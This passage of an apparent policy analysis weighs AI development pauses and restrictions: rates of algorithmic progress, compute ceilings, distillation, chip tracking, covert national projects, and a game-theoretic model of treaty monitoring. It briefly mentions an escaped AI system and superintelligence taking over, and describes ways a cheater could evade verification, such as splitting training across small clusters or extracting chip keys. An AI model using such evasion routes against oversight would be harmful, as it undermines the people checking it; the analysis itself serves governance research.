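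A rival would also find it hard to choose when to attack. The clearest trigger would be AI research that no longer needed people, but METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this automation is arriving gradually, so a rival might never see a single event that justified a strike.

MAIM may be more useful as a reason to negotiate. A country that could disable its rival's project could demand inspections instead. Barnett and Scher hope mutual sabotage might lead to a verified halt.

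### Adapting instead of stopping

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think AI executives and some of their strongest critics wrongly assume that superintelligence would transform society whatever institutions did. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will determine how fast it changes the world. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but companies still need years to test the drugs on patients. Reformers should therefore ask how to make trials faster.

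They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they have less confidence in alignment alone or in stopping models from spreading. They want governments to reform institutions and invest in resilience, which is society's ability to absorb harm and recover. They call resilience the most neglected defence.

Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research, because expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that frontier AI agents wrote in their tests. METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up covers well-specified tasks, so it does not refute this. But AI may not need to do open-ended research on its own to speed up its development, as the acceleration at Anthropic shows.

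The main objection to relying on adaptation is that bottlenecks slow people who follow the rules. A terrorist with a new virus does not wait for a clinical trial as a hospital does, and neither would an escaped AI system. Barnett and Scher add that biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against. Recovery also requires people to still be in control, so resilience offers little protection against a superintelligence that has already taken over.

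Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (*Load-Bearing*, 2026) warn that AI is spreading through critical infrastructure in the United States faster than the ability to guard against its risks is growing. This supports the claim that resilience is neglected, but it also suggests that institutions are struggling to adapt at the present speed. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can gain valuable time, so supporters of a pause could adopt most of the programme Kapoor and colleagues propose and use the delay to carry it out.

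## How fast better algorithms and cheaper chips would weaken a ban

Every ban described so far relies on controlling large clusters of chips, so it can last only while dangerous AI systems need large clusters. Diffusion, the spread of chips, methods or trained models from the leader to others, gradually removes that need. If this takes forty years, a long pause gives researchers time to learn how to build superintelligence safely, but if it takes three, the pause would end before they had learned much, which strengthens the case for letting one careful project go ahead.

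### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

The rate of algorithmic progress is the factor by which better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability each year. Researchers could best measure it by training old designs at today's scale, but that would be very expensive, so they mostly study models that companies have already released. Anson Ho describes two ways of doing this in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). One is to pick a level of ability, find the model that reached it with the least compute at each date, and see how fast the requirement falls. The other is to fit a statistical formula that links ability, compute and date. The data for both are poor because companies often keep their training compute secret, benchmarks become too easy after a few years, and some models do better on benchmarks than in real use.

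Ho and colleagues published the standard estimate of how fast better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a fixed level of performance in 2024. Using 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, they found that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports. At that rate, it falls roughly threefold each year. Progress was uneven. The transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, which Scher and colleagues count as about two years of progress at once.

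Later estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two- to sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives four- to eightfold, depending on which of Meta's Llama models it uses for calibration. Ho's best guess is now tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 post by Aaron Scher of MIRI. Scher looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and got 16-fold or about 60-fold a year, depending on how he averaged the results. His overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. For example, the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, and the newer model performed better with about a tenth of the training compute.

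Scher measures *catch-up*, or how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to match an existing ability. This can be faster than progress at the frontier, because followers know the goal is possible and can train on the leader's outputs. A critic objected that Scher's estimates ranged from about 1.2-fold to more than 19,000-fold a year, depending on the level of ability and the models he included, and that developers may have tuned newer models to the benchmarks. The critic still expected somebody to match one of DeepSeek's best models within a year using about a thirteenth of the compute.

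Other researchers' estimates are much lower. Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that, apart from the transformer and one correction to how developers sized their models, the core learning methods have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. Byrnes says he has no experience training language models. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts the rate at about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay the same. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, and found a combined gain of 1.57-fold a year.

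The estimates differ partly because the researchers measured different things. The low estimates leave out reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent improvement, and Patel and Han's models were too small to benefit from some methods. The high estimates include gains from the help of stronger models, and perhaps from some tuning to benchmarks. Threefold a year is a convenient middle case, but recent progress may well have been faster.

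### From 10²⁷ operations to 10²⁴

Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10²⁷ operations today, and a treaty forbids training runs above 10²⁴, as MIRI's draft does. The capability fits under the limit once methods have improved a thousandfold. If they improve by a factor *g* each year, this takes

ln(1,000) ÷ ln(*g*) years

which is about 6.3 years when *g* is 3.

A ban would also slow research by leaving researchers less compute for experiments. Like Cotra's simple model, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical model of AI treaties, assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of the compute devoted to it. Cutting that compute to a quarter would then halve the pace and double the wait to 12.6 years. Cutting it to a hundredth would make the wait ten times as long as with no cut.

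Cheaper chips let more people afford a training run, though the run still needs the same number of operations. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that computing power per dollar grows about 1.3-fold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives an average of 1.5-fold a year over six decades. The last column of the table uses the lower figure.

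| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | Years until the run fits under 10²⁴ | Years until it costs a thousandth as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20× | Scher's guess for catch-up | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 10× | Ho's best guess | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 3× | History from 2012 to 2023 | 6.3 | 5.1 |
| 1.7× | History, with a quarter of the research compute | 12.6 | 8.5 |
| 1.6× | Gundlach's estimate | 14.7 | 9.4 |
| 1.3× | Byrnes's estimate | 26 | 13 |
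| 1.1× | History, with a hundredth of the research compute | 63 | 19 |

At 2025 prices, a project would need about $3 billion worth of H100s to perform 10²⁷ operations in eight months. A thousandth of that is $3 million, which many companies and universities could afford.

In the bottom row, cheaper chips matter more than better algorithms, so a government that drastically slowed research would still have to watch the chip industry. But the 1.3-fold trend might not continue under a ban. It depends on manufacturers spending heavily on new designs, and MIRI's draft would restrict work on more efficient AI chips and deny new ones to most unmonitored buyers.

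The falling cost of matching GPT-2 suggests that the middle rows are realistic. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training the model in 2019, and by early 2026 anyone could train one of similar ability for $73. Byrnes's rough guess is that this 600-fold fall came from sixfold cheaper hardware, eightfold better data, fivefold better learning methods and 2.5-fold better use of the chips. At the same pace, a thousandfold fall would take about seven and a half years.

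Governments could lower the ceiling as methods improved, but at the threefold annual rate they would have to cut it from 10²⁴ to 10²¹ operations in 6.3 years to keep the same protection. MIRI's draft would not require reports below 10²² operations, which is ten times that lower ceiling. Hausenloy and colleagues, who want a single project, also concede that a compute limit may become unworkable as advanced models get cheaper to build.

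### What sixteen chips can do

MIRI's draft leaves clusters of up to sixteen H100s unmonitored. Each can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers. At half that speed, the whole cluster manages 8 × 10¹⁵, so

10²⁴ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds, or four years

10²² ÷ (8 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.25 × 10⁶ seconds, or two weeks

Training with 8-bit numbers would halve both times, which is why the calculation for MIRI's draft gave two years rather than four.

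The owner of such a cluster could cross the reporting line in two weeks without anybody noticing, but would need years to reach the prohibited level. That delay is reassuring only while a model trained on the cluster is harmless. In one year the sixteen chips perform about 2.5 × 10²³ operations. If methods improve threefold a year, then after seven and a half years that will be enough to train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁷ operations today. By then a cluster that cost $500,000 in 2025 might cost about $70,000.

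To prevent this, governments would have to lower the size limit for unmonitored clusters as fast as methods improved. At a threefold improvement a year, the limit would fall from sixteen chips to five after one year and to one after two and a half. Even at 1.6-fold a year, it would reach one chip in six years, and inspectors would then have to track individual chips.

### Whether progress needs large experiments

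The longest waits in the table depend on research slowing down when compute is scarce. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues give the best evidence that it would in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They removed modern improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. All the changes they tested, including the switch from the older LSTM design, together cut the compute needed by less than a factor of ten, whereas the 2024 study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain since 2012.

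Most of the gap seems to come from the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, and that advantage grows with scale. If the trend continues up to about 10²² operations, the switch to early transformers produced a 352-fold gain at that scale. In 2022, developers learned that their models were too large for the amount of data they used, and balancing the two produced another 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes explain 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could account for.

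Much of the progress that looked like a stream of new discoveries may therefore have come from companies buying more chips and getting more out of two old discoveries. A treaty that froze the size of training runs would stop this kind of progress, and Gundlach and colleagues expect that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) similarly found that the most valuable advances it examined tended to need a lot of compute, and that some of them made a small model slightly worse.

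However, the largest transformer in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments had only 29 million weights, and Ho points out that their conclusions about large models extend the trend by around five orders of magnitude. MIRI's ceiling is also almost 80 times the scale at which they calculated the 352-fold gain, so anyone training just below it could still use methods that work best at large scale.

Peter Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He listed 36 innovations that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute the researchers behind each one had used. Half would have been possible with only eight H100s. Half would also have been possible with no more operations than it took to train GPT-2. The experiments that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which sixteen H100s could repeat in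 less than an hour and a half.

His count covers only the published experiments behind successful ideas, so it leaves out failed experiments and often the later tests of whether an idea still helps in a large model. The compute used to develop new innovations was also growing about 2.5-fold a year, so by 2028 a typical one might take 10²⁴ operations and a thousand H100s. But researchers with fewer chips would probably look for ideas that take less compute to test.

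The two studies are compatible because Barnett examines how much computing power it takes to find a new method, while Gundlach and colleagues examine how much the method then saves. A small laboratory could invent a method as important as the transformer without realising it, since the advantage might look modest in a small model. Many other ideas look good in small models and fail in large ones. Without large experiments, researchers would still have new ideas but would have trouble telling which ones work in large models.

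Better data may be harder to restrict than better algorithms. In Patel and Han's experiments, improvements in datasets between 2019 and 2025 reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, while improvements in model designs and training methods reduced it by a factor of only 3.7. Data quality probably matters less for large models, which can train on a lot of poor text without much harm. MIRI's research ban covers choosing and generating training data, but an inspector might struggle to tell whether somebody is cleaning up text for a search engine or for an illegal model.

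AI systems could also make up for the missing chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that, with the same compute, research goes ten times as fast with AI at the level of top human experts as with AI that only automates coding. That speed-up would cut the 63-year wait back to 6.3 years.

A limit on compute would probably slow research considerably, but it seems unwise to count on the limit alone for much more than a decade. To get the several decades that MIRI wants, governments would also have to ban research effectively and stop AI systems from doing it instead.

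### Training across scattered sites

In an ordinary training run, thousands of chips exchange results after every step, so developers put them close together and connect them with fast links. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett warns that somebody could use such methods to split a forbidden run among clusters each small enough to escape monitoring. AI companies and smaller groups continue to publish improvements to these methods.

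If slow connections between clusters did not reduce efficiency, four clusters of sixteen H100s, costing about $2 million at 2025 prices, could perform 10²⁴ operations in a year. Reaching 10²⁷ in a year would take almost 4,000 such clusters, with 63,000 chips worth about $2 billion. Scattering chips would therefore be a cheap way to break MIRI's ceiling, but training a frontier model would still be expensive. After five years of threefold annual progress, sixteen or seventeen clusters could do what would take 4,000 today.

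MIRI's draft tries to prevent this by limiting memory as well as speed. An unmonitored cluster may have no more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory on its AI chips, the amount in sixteen H100s. With common training methods, each weight takes about 16 bytes, so the cluster could train a model with around 80 billion weights, compared with DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion. Several sites could each hold part of a larger model, but they would have to exchange much more data. Barnett suggests that governments could also lower the limit on cluster size, ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or leave the search to intelligence agencies. A skilled evader might disguise the traffic, and a lower limit would mean inspecting more people.

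Barnett does not describe anyone training a frontier model across sites this small, so for now the possibility is mainly a reason to restrict research on such training before it gets much better.

### A new method that needs little compute

All these calculations assume gradual improvement. Byrnes expects a different kind of AI eventually to replace language models and to reach human-level ability with very little compute and without huge datasets. If so, a ban based on chips could fail abruptly. Barnett gives the extreme case in which a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model, and thinks a discovery that allowed this would be almost impossible to reverse.

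There is some historical evidence for sudden jumps, since most of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured came from only two changes. Developers made another jump when they taught models to reason at length before answering. By one estimate, this was equivalent to using about ten times as much training compute, or to two years of progress at the threefold rate. But reasoning models cost more to run, and none of these advances would have let someone with a few chips overtake a company with a huge data centre.

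There is little evidence that a cheap method of building superintelligence is close, and no good way to rule one out. This uncertainty is as much a problem for a restriction as for a pause, because under either, someone outside any authorised laboratory could discover such a method. A restriction has the advantage if its project finishes first.

### What outsiders could take from a working project

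Unlike a pause, a restriction would let the authorised project keep discovering better methods and training more capable models. These could spread, since outsiders would try to get hold of both.

The model itself is the most dangerous thing a thief could take. Barnett notes that developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but only a few to run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A thief's costs would also fall quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has been falling five- to tenfold a year, partly because of competition between companies.

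If a project trained a model too dangerous to keep, deleting it would not fully solve the problem, because other countries might never be sure it was gone. Developers save many copies during training and spread them over many chips, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that no copy survives. Barnett therefore argues that governments should stop such models from being trained at all, which favors a pause over a restriction.

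Outsiders may not need to steal the weights, because they could use *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's performance and took 3% of the compute to train. Distillation helps a follower get close to the leader with little compute, but does not by itself take the follower further.

Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. It is unclear how much it has helped Chinese developers. In the Epoch AI article, Ho suggests that distillation may have helped DeepSeek a lot to nearly match OpenAI's first reasoning model within months, but that fast progress in methods and data also makes this less surprising. He also cites Nathan Lambert, who argued that distillation does not fully explain how Chinese models have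 been catching up with American ones.

If followers depend mainly on distillation, the project could protect much of its lead by keeping its best model away from customers. If their own research matters more, secrecy would help less, because capable rivals would keep improving on their own. Secrecy would be especially difficult for MacAskill's proposed project, because it attracts members by promising them access to its AI. His proposal would also let countries train models with up to 10²⁷ operations without permission. At DistilBERT's ratio, a country could use a legal training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations to imitate a model that took 10²⁸. That ratio comes from a small model and may not apply to a frontier system, but the project would at least have to limit how many answers any customer could collect.

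Scher's estimate of catch-up gives a rough idea of how much a leading project could speed up its followers. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 20-fold a year, a capability that first took 10²⁷ operations fits under the 10²⁴ limit after 2.3 years, compared with 6.3 years at the threefold rate. A well-guarded project would leak less than the companies in Scher's data, many of which sold access to their models or published the weights. Even so, a restriction to one project might stop working sooner than a pause, though it only has to last until the project finishes.

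A pause would cut off the supply of stronger models, but developers could still distil existing ones, so today's abilities would keep getting cheaper. Outsiders could also continue their research wherever governments failed to stop it. Without a project at the frontier, governments would find it harder to know how low to set compute limits. Barnett sees no reliable warning signs before control becomes impossible. Researchers at an authorised project could measure how little compute a dangerous capability needs and tell inspectors before anyone else found out. But rivals would want to steal those measurements, because they would show which methods were worth copying.

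## Whether a secret project could be found and answered in time

A limit on AI development is worth little if a country can break it unnoticed. A *covert project* is frontier development that one country hides from the other parties to an agreement. Inspectors don't have to make such a project impossible, as long as they find it early enough for the other countries to act before it overtakes them. The time available for this is the *response window*.

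### Counting and locating chips

The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) treats computing power as one of the most promising things to check, because nobody can build frontier AI without it. Governments could look for suspicious data centres or track the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer the second approach. A cheat could spread a training run across many sites, and a hidden site may be hard to spot, but only a few companies make the chips.

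Owners would first declare their chips. Inspectors would then visit, count them and install cameras so that nobody could remove any without being seen. This requires permission to enter but no new technology.

Sales records would help governments find chips that owners had not declared. Under Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, governments would trace chips through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The biggest data centres are easy to find without these records, because they are the size of small cities and use a whole power station's output, but governments would need the records to find the rest. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) lists more than 500 systems from public information, but these account for only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

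Even complete sales records would not show where smuggled chips ended up. In a working paper announced by CNAS (2025), an American think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimate that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. Their estimates range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. With that much uncertainty, an auditor could hardly tell an honest Chinese declaration from one that left out 100,000 chips.

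Future chips might report their own location. A chip would answer signals from servers in known places, and the delay would show the maximum distance between them. Since nothing travels faster than light, a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. But the chip has to prove its identity with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in its place.

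### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors who know where a chip is still have to find out whether it is doing forbidden work. One method resembles bookkeeping. The owner of a data centre registers every job, proves that the register is accurate, and shows that too few hours are left over for an illegal training run. The margin is small. At half their top speed, 10,000 H100s reach the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty in

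10²⁴ ÷ (10⁴ × 5 × 10¹⁴) = 2 × 10⁵ seconds

or about 56 hours. A cheat could spread those hours over a year, so the owner would have to account for more than 99% of the year's chip time.

Auditors could test the register by repeating some of the jobs and comparing the results. But no company wants to show its code and weights to a rival government, so the jobs would have to be rerun on a computer that both sides trusted. Scher and Thiergart say this would be difficult.

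*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to record the evidence without such a computer. Devices on every cable between the data centre and the outside world would compute a *hash* of the data passing through, a short fingerprint that reveals nothing useful about the data but changes if anyone alters them. An auditor could later demand the data behind any hash, and the owner could not substitute a harmless version because its hash would not match.

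*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, which MIRI hosts, describes how auditors could use such records. They would pick some at random and repeat the work on computers not connected to any network. Small, simple devices would do the hashing and comparing, so each side would have to secure only those devices, not the powerful computers. Random sampling keeps the work manageable. If 1% of the records were false, auditors who checked 300 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

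Network taps on the cables connecting a data centre to the outside should be cheap. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that their initial cost would be less than 0.01% of the data centre's. Far more data moves between chips inside the building, and monitoring that traffic would probably have to begin gradually.

Inspectors could also make some kinds of cheating impractical. Training a model requires far more traffic between chips than running a chatbot, so a group of 128 chips with fast internal links and a very slow outside connection could serve customers but contribute little to a large training run elsewhere. A secure processor attached to each chip could save copies of the chip's memory or control which other chips it connects to. A casing could destroy the chip if somebody tampered with it.

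These methods are at very different stages:

| Method | What it could reveal or prevent | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Removal of declared chips | Usable now |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Almost any violation that staff know about | Usable now |
| Chips that report their location | Movement of declared chips | Needs more secure chips |
| Slow outside connections | Participation in a large, scattered training run | Needs small changes to existing technology |
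| Secure processors on chips | Unapproved work or connections | Up to two years for one version, which could fit existing chips |
| Hashes and repeated jobs | False records of a site's work | Needs development and testing |

The table mostly follows Scher and Thiergart, who wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed needed years of research. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a non-specialist's overview from 1 December, reports that the technical tools are still not ready. If governments agreed to a pause today, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let them turn the data centres back on.

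A complete shutdown is currently the easiest to verify, because an inspector can easily see whether a data centre is running. MIRI's draft lets people keep using existing models, so it needs either new verification tools or a lot of idle chips. A restriction to one project could rely on the simple check everywhere except at the authorised project. A supervised slowdown depends most on new technology, because many developers would be training models at once.

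Plan A estimates that the technology could be ready in one or two years. In the interview by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo says the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and thinks it would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the price of each new data centre. These costs are small compared with what companies spend on AI, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

Friedman is more sceptical of Plan A's verification, which its supporters call "trustless". Each government would still have to trust the original chip declarations, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and the rules for classifying what they found, and trust its rival not to use inspections for spying. Another critic points out that an official would have to decide whether a discrepancy is a bookkeeping error or the first sign of a covert project, and may choose the innocent explanation if they want the agreement to survive.

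Some promises would remain hard to check even with good tools. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political difficulties with detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. Two countries might therefore be able to verify a limit on large training runs long before they could verify how each other's armed forces used the finished models.

### Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers

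josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, distinguishes methods that need the other country's cooperation from those that don't. Inspectors and hashes cover only the sites that a government declares. To find the others, its rivals would have to rely on satellites, spies and people willing to talk.

A large covert project would be hard to hide from all of them. At 700 watts each, 500,000 H100s would use 350 megawatts before cooling, as much as a small power station produces, though newer chips could do the same work with less. The project would also need engineers, guards and suppliers. If 200 people knew about it and each had an independent 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is

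1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

The real chance could be much lower, because a government would choose loyal staff and might threaten their families. Scher and Thiergart still expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well, partly because these methods can uncover many kinds of violation. One participant in the online discussion of Plan A thought spies would be more than 70% likely to uncover a covert project if governments had also dismantled the chip industry. That is a guess, but even a moderate chance of discovery may deter a government with a lot to lose.

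### The chips that nobody finds

The AI Futures Project expects that governments would locate 98.5% of existing chips, leaving up to 1.5% for a covert project. According to Astral Codex Ten, the team calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo similarly says that about 99% of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that owners could declare.

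The secret Chinese project in the scenario has about 500,000 H100-equivalents beneath a hydroelectric dam. The 1.5% figure seems to be a share of China's chips rather than the world's, because 500,000 is 1.5% of 33 million, while 1.5% of the world's 200 million would be three million.

In the scenario, this project would need more than ten years to reach superintelligence, while an open race would have reached it about a year after the pause began, mainly because the project has so little computing power. About half of the world's chips in the scenario do AI research, so the project would have 1/200 as much research compute as everyone else combined. If the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, as in Cotra's simple model, the project would be √200, or about 14, times slower and would take about 14 years to make one year of progress.

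The result of this rough calculation, which is not the AI Futures Project's own model, depends heavily on the number of hidden chips. Three million would reduce the 14 years to about six. China also makes some of its own chips, and its government could falsify factory records before the auditors arrived.

The estimate also assumes that the project gets little outside help, even though the project could use every algorithm that companies published under Plan A. But many of its chips might fail within about five years, and replacing them would create new chances to discover the project. The authors also expect better lie detectors and monitoring to make them very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists.

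*Additional research for Plan A* says that many team members had different intuitions about covert projects, and that further work could significantly improve the analysis. "More than a decade" is a reasonable estimate for a small project that gets few new chips, but given this uncertainty, it is not a safe minimum.

### Cheating against a moving frontier

In the interview by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo argues that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep up with lawful developers, who would continue to add chips under Plan A. After several years of secret work, the project might have a model worse than one anybody could rent.

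During a pause the frontier stays where it is, so even a slow secret project gets closer to it every year. A member of the team imagined a case in which negotiations about restarting development were still deadlocked in 2040. By then a secret project might have improved its algorithms ten- or a hundredfold and be only a few years from fully automating AI research. Continued development has an advantage over a pause here because the frontier keeps moving. Restricting development to one authorised project has the same advantage, as long as that project keeps advancing and guards its discoveries.

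But a moving frontier also gives a successful cheater more to exploit. One participant in the discussion noted that Plan A would fill the world with data centres and robots, so a government with a secretly superior AI could try to seize some of them and quickly become dominant. In a world with few chips, that government would first have to build an industry, which other countries would probably notice and bomb. The same participant doubted that the United States or China would cheat if both feared AI enough to dismantle the chip industry. Another replied that each would still gain power from an AI slightly better than the treaty allowed, however dangerous both thought AI was.

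Kokotajlo's argument seems stronger when the secret project is slow than when it finds a much better method. MIRI would also object that legally allowing developers to build more capable AI makes cheating less useful only by giving many of them a dangerous system.

### How long a rival needs to catch up

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how long a country has to respond to a secret advance. Suppose the leader stops and a follower secretly continues. The follower's own research advances at a steady speed *a*. It also benefits from diffusion, which closes a share *d* of the remaining gap each month. If the gap is *G*, it shrinks by *a* + *dG* a month. The follower catches up after

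T* = ln(1 + u) ÷ d months

where *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader stops, or *dG*/*a*.

Gan uses two figures from the AI Futures Project, a six-month lag for the follower and a catch-up time of 12 months. These imply that *u* is about 3.9 and *d* about 13%, since ln(4.9) ÷ 0.132 ≈ 12. Diffusion would then supply 80% of the follower's progress at first. As the follower gets closer, it has less to copy, so it needs 12 months to close a six-month lead. A follower that reached the same speed through its own research alone would need only six months.

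The 80% is calculated from the two inputs, not measured. If the lead were four months, diffusion would have to supply 94%, and if it were eight months, 58%.

The equation also gives some support to Kokotajlo's argument. A leader never loses its lead if it keeps moving at least as fast as the follower's own research, which in this example is about a fifth of the leader's former speed. But the lead can become uncomfortably small. If the leader slowed to half speed, its lead would settle at about 37% of its original size. If the leader then stopped, a follower could catch up within seven months.

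### Why time runs out during a pause

If both countries pause, the gap between their best AI systems stays the same, but in Gan's model they keep adding chips. Compute doubles every six months, which doubles effective research capacity every year, so a secret project that starts later catches up sooner. The catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two. Inspectors who need ten months to discover a violation would be fast enough if it began on the first day, but too slow if it began a year later.

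Gan then asks whether both countries would still want to cooperate. The model gives each country a payoff that combines its chance of survival, its share of control over the outcome and its costs:

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Each country prefers a shared pause to a race, but would gain most by cheating while the other kept its promise. If monitors catch the cheat in time, the other country restarts development and both end up in a race worth 1.0. With a probability *p* of timely discovery, cheating stops being attractive when

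1.0*p* + 3.2(1 − *p*) ≤ 2.5, so *p* ≥ 32%

Monitors can reach a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time by looking hard for a short time or less hard for a longer time. If they make *m* findings a month on average during a response window of *w* months, their chance of catching the cheat in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*), so *mw* has to be at least 0.383.

Monitoring costs each country 27*m*, and cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than a race. Neither country will therefore pay for more than 1.5 ÷ 27 = 1/18 of a finding a month, or one finding every 18 months on average. At that intensity, the response window has to be at least

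0.383 × 18 ≈ 6.89 months

Cooperation is possible only while the follower would need longer than this to catch up:

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time | Slowest average detection that still deters | Value of cooperation after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 31 months | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 22 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 19 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 15 months | 0.70 |

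The catch-up time reaches the critical 6.89 months in month 18.9. By month 24, monitoring good enough to deter cheating would cost so much that both countries would rather race. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would last until month 31.8, when a cheat could no longer catch up before the planned 36-month pause ended. If it cost twice as much, cooperation could not start.

A slow response also shortens the agreement. If the leader needed one month to restart after a discovery, cooperation would end in month 14.8, and a two-month delay would bring that forward to month 10.9. Cooperation would also end in month 10.9 if compute doubled every three months instead of six. If compute did not grow, the catch-up time for a fixed gap would stay the same, which is an argument for MIRI's limits on new chips and for Habryka's version of Plan A. Even then, better algorithms could have an effect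 similar to that of compute growth.

Countries can extend the agreement by also promising to do equally good safety research. This makes cooperation more valuable and, in Gan's example, moves the date from month 18.9 to month 25.5. Inspectors might check both promises during the same visits.

With the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating, a government that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Reducing this to 10% at the start of the pause would take more than three times as much monitoring as either country would pay for. A leader who overestimated the benefits of cheating could therefore do a lot of damage even under a well-designed agreement.

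### Agreements between near equals

A follower with as much compute as the leader would rely less on diffusion and close a six-month gap in 4.4 months. Deterring such a follower would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than either country would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would shrink to 3.45 months and an agreement could begin.

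When the two countries are level, a secret advance immediately puts the cheating country ahead, so an agreement can work only if a small lead is not enough to win. Cooperation would last until month 12.4 if the cheating country needed a 12-month lead, but it would never start if six months were enough.

This is a problem for Plan A, which deliberately lets other countries catch up and prevents either side from gaining chips faster than the other. The policies that make the deal attractive to China also leave less time to respond if either China or the United States cheats. The planned five-year pause at expert level would therefore need much cheaper monitoring than in Gan's main example, or monitoring that improved every year. If development were restricted to one international project, that project could keep a large lead over outsiders, but its members would still have to watch one another,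 because each might want to copy the project's model and continue alone.

### The simulated risk of catastrophe

Gan also simulates the whole period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Without a slowdown, the leader gets through it in 18 months. Powerful systems are dangerous to keep and more capable ones are dangerous to train, but safety research reduces both dangers. The simulation starts from an assumed 75% chance that the leader alone would cause a catastrophe at full speed. The results depend heavily on whether the danger ends when the first country finishes:

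| | Danger ends when the first country finishes | Danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| The leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

In the more favourable case, a shared 12-month pause leaves a risk of 27%, hardly better than the 29% when the leader pauses alone. But an agreement can last longer. A leader pausing alone has to resume after 12 months or lose its lead, whereas a shared 36-month pause would reduce the risk to 2.3%.

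In the simulation, most of the benefit comes from safety research rather than the delay itself. If the leader stopped for 12 months but used its chips only to serve customers, the risk would still be 71%. The simulation assumes that researchers learn as fast when capability isn't advancing as when it is, which MIRI's critics doubt.

The low figures for long pauses also depend on nobody cheating. In the main example, cooperation ends before month 19, so the countries could not reach the 7% or 2.3% without cheaper monitoring or some other improvement to the agreement.

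### How much the dates depend on assumptions

Gan does not present month 18.9 as a forecast. The model's values for survival, control and the cost of monitoring are arbitrary and not based on evidence. Small changes in the assumptions also make a large difference. If the leader expected to win 55% of the control in a race instead of 50%, the follower would have less to gain from cooperating, and the agreement would last only until month 10.8.

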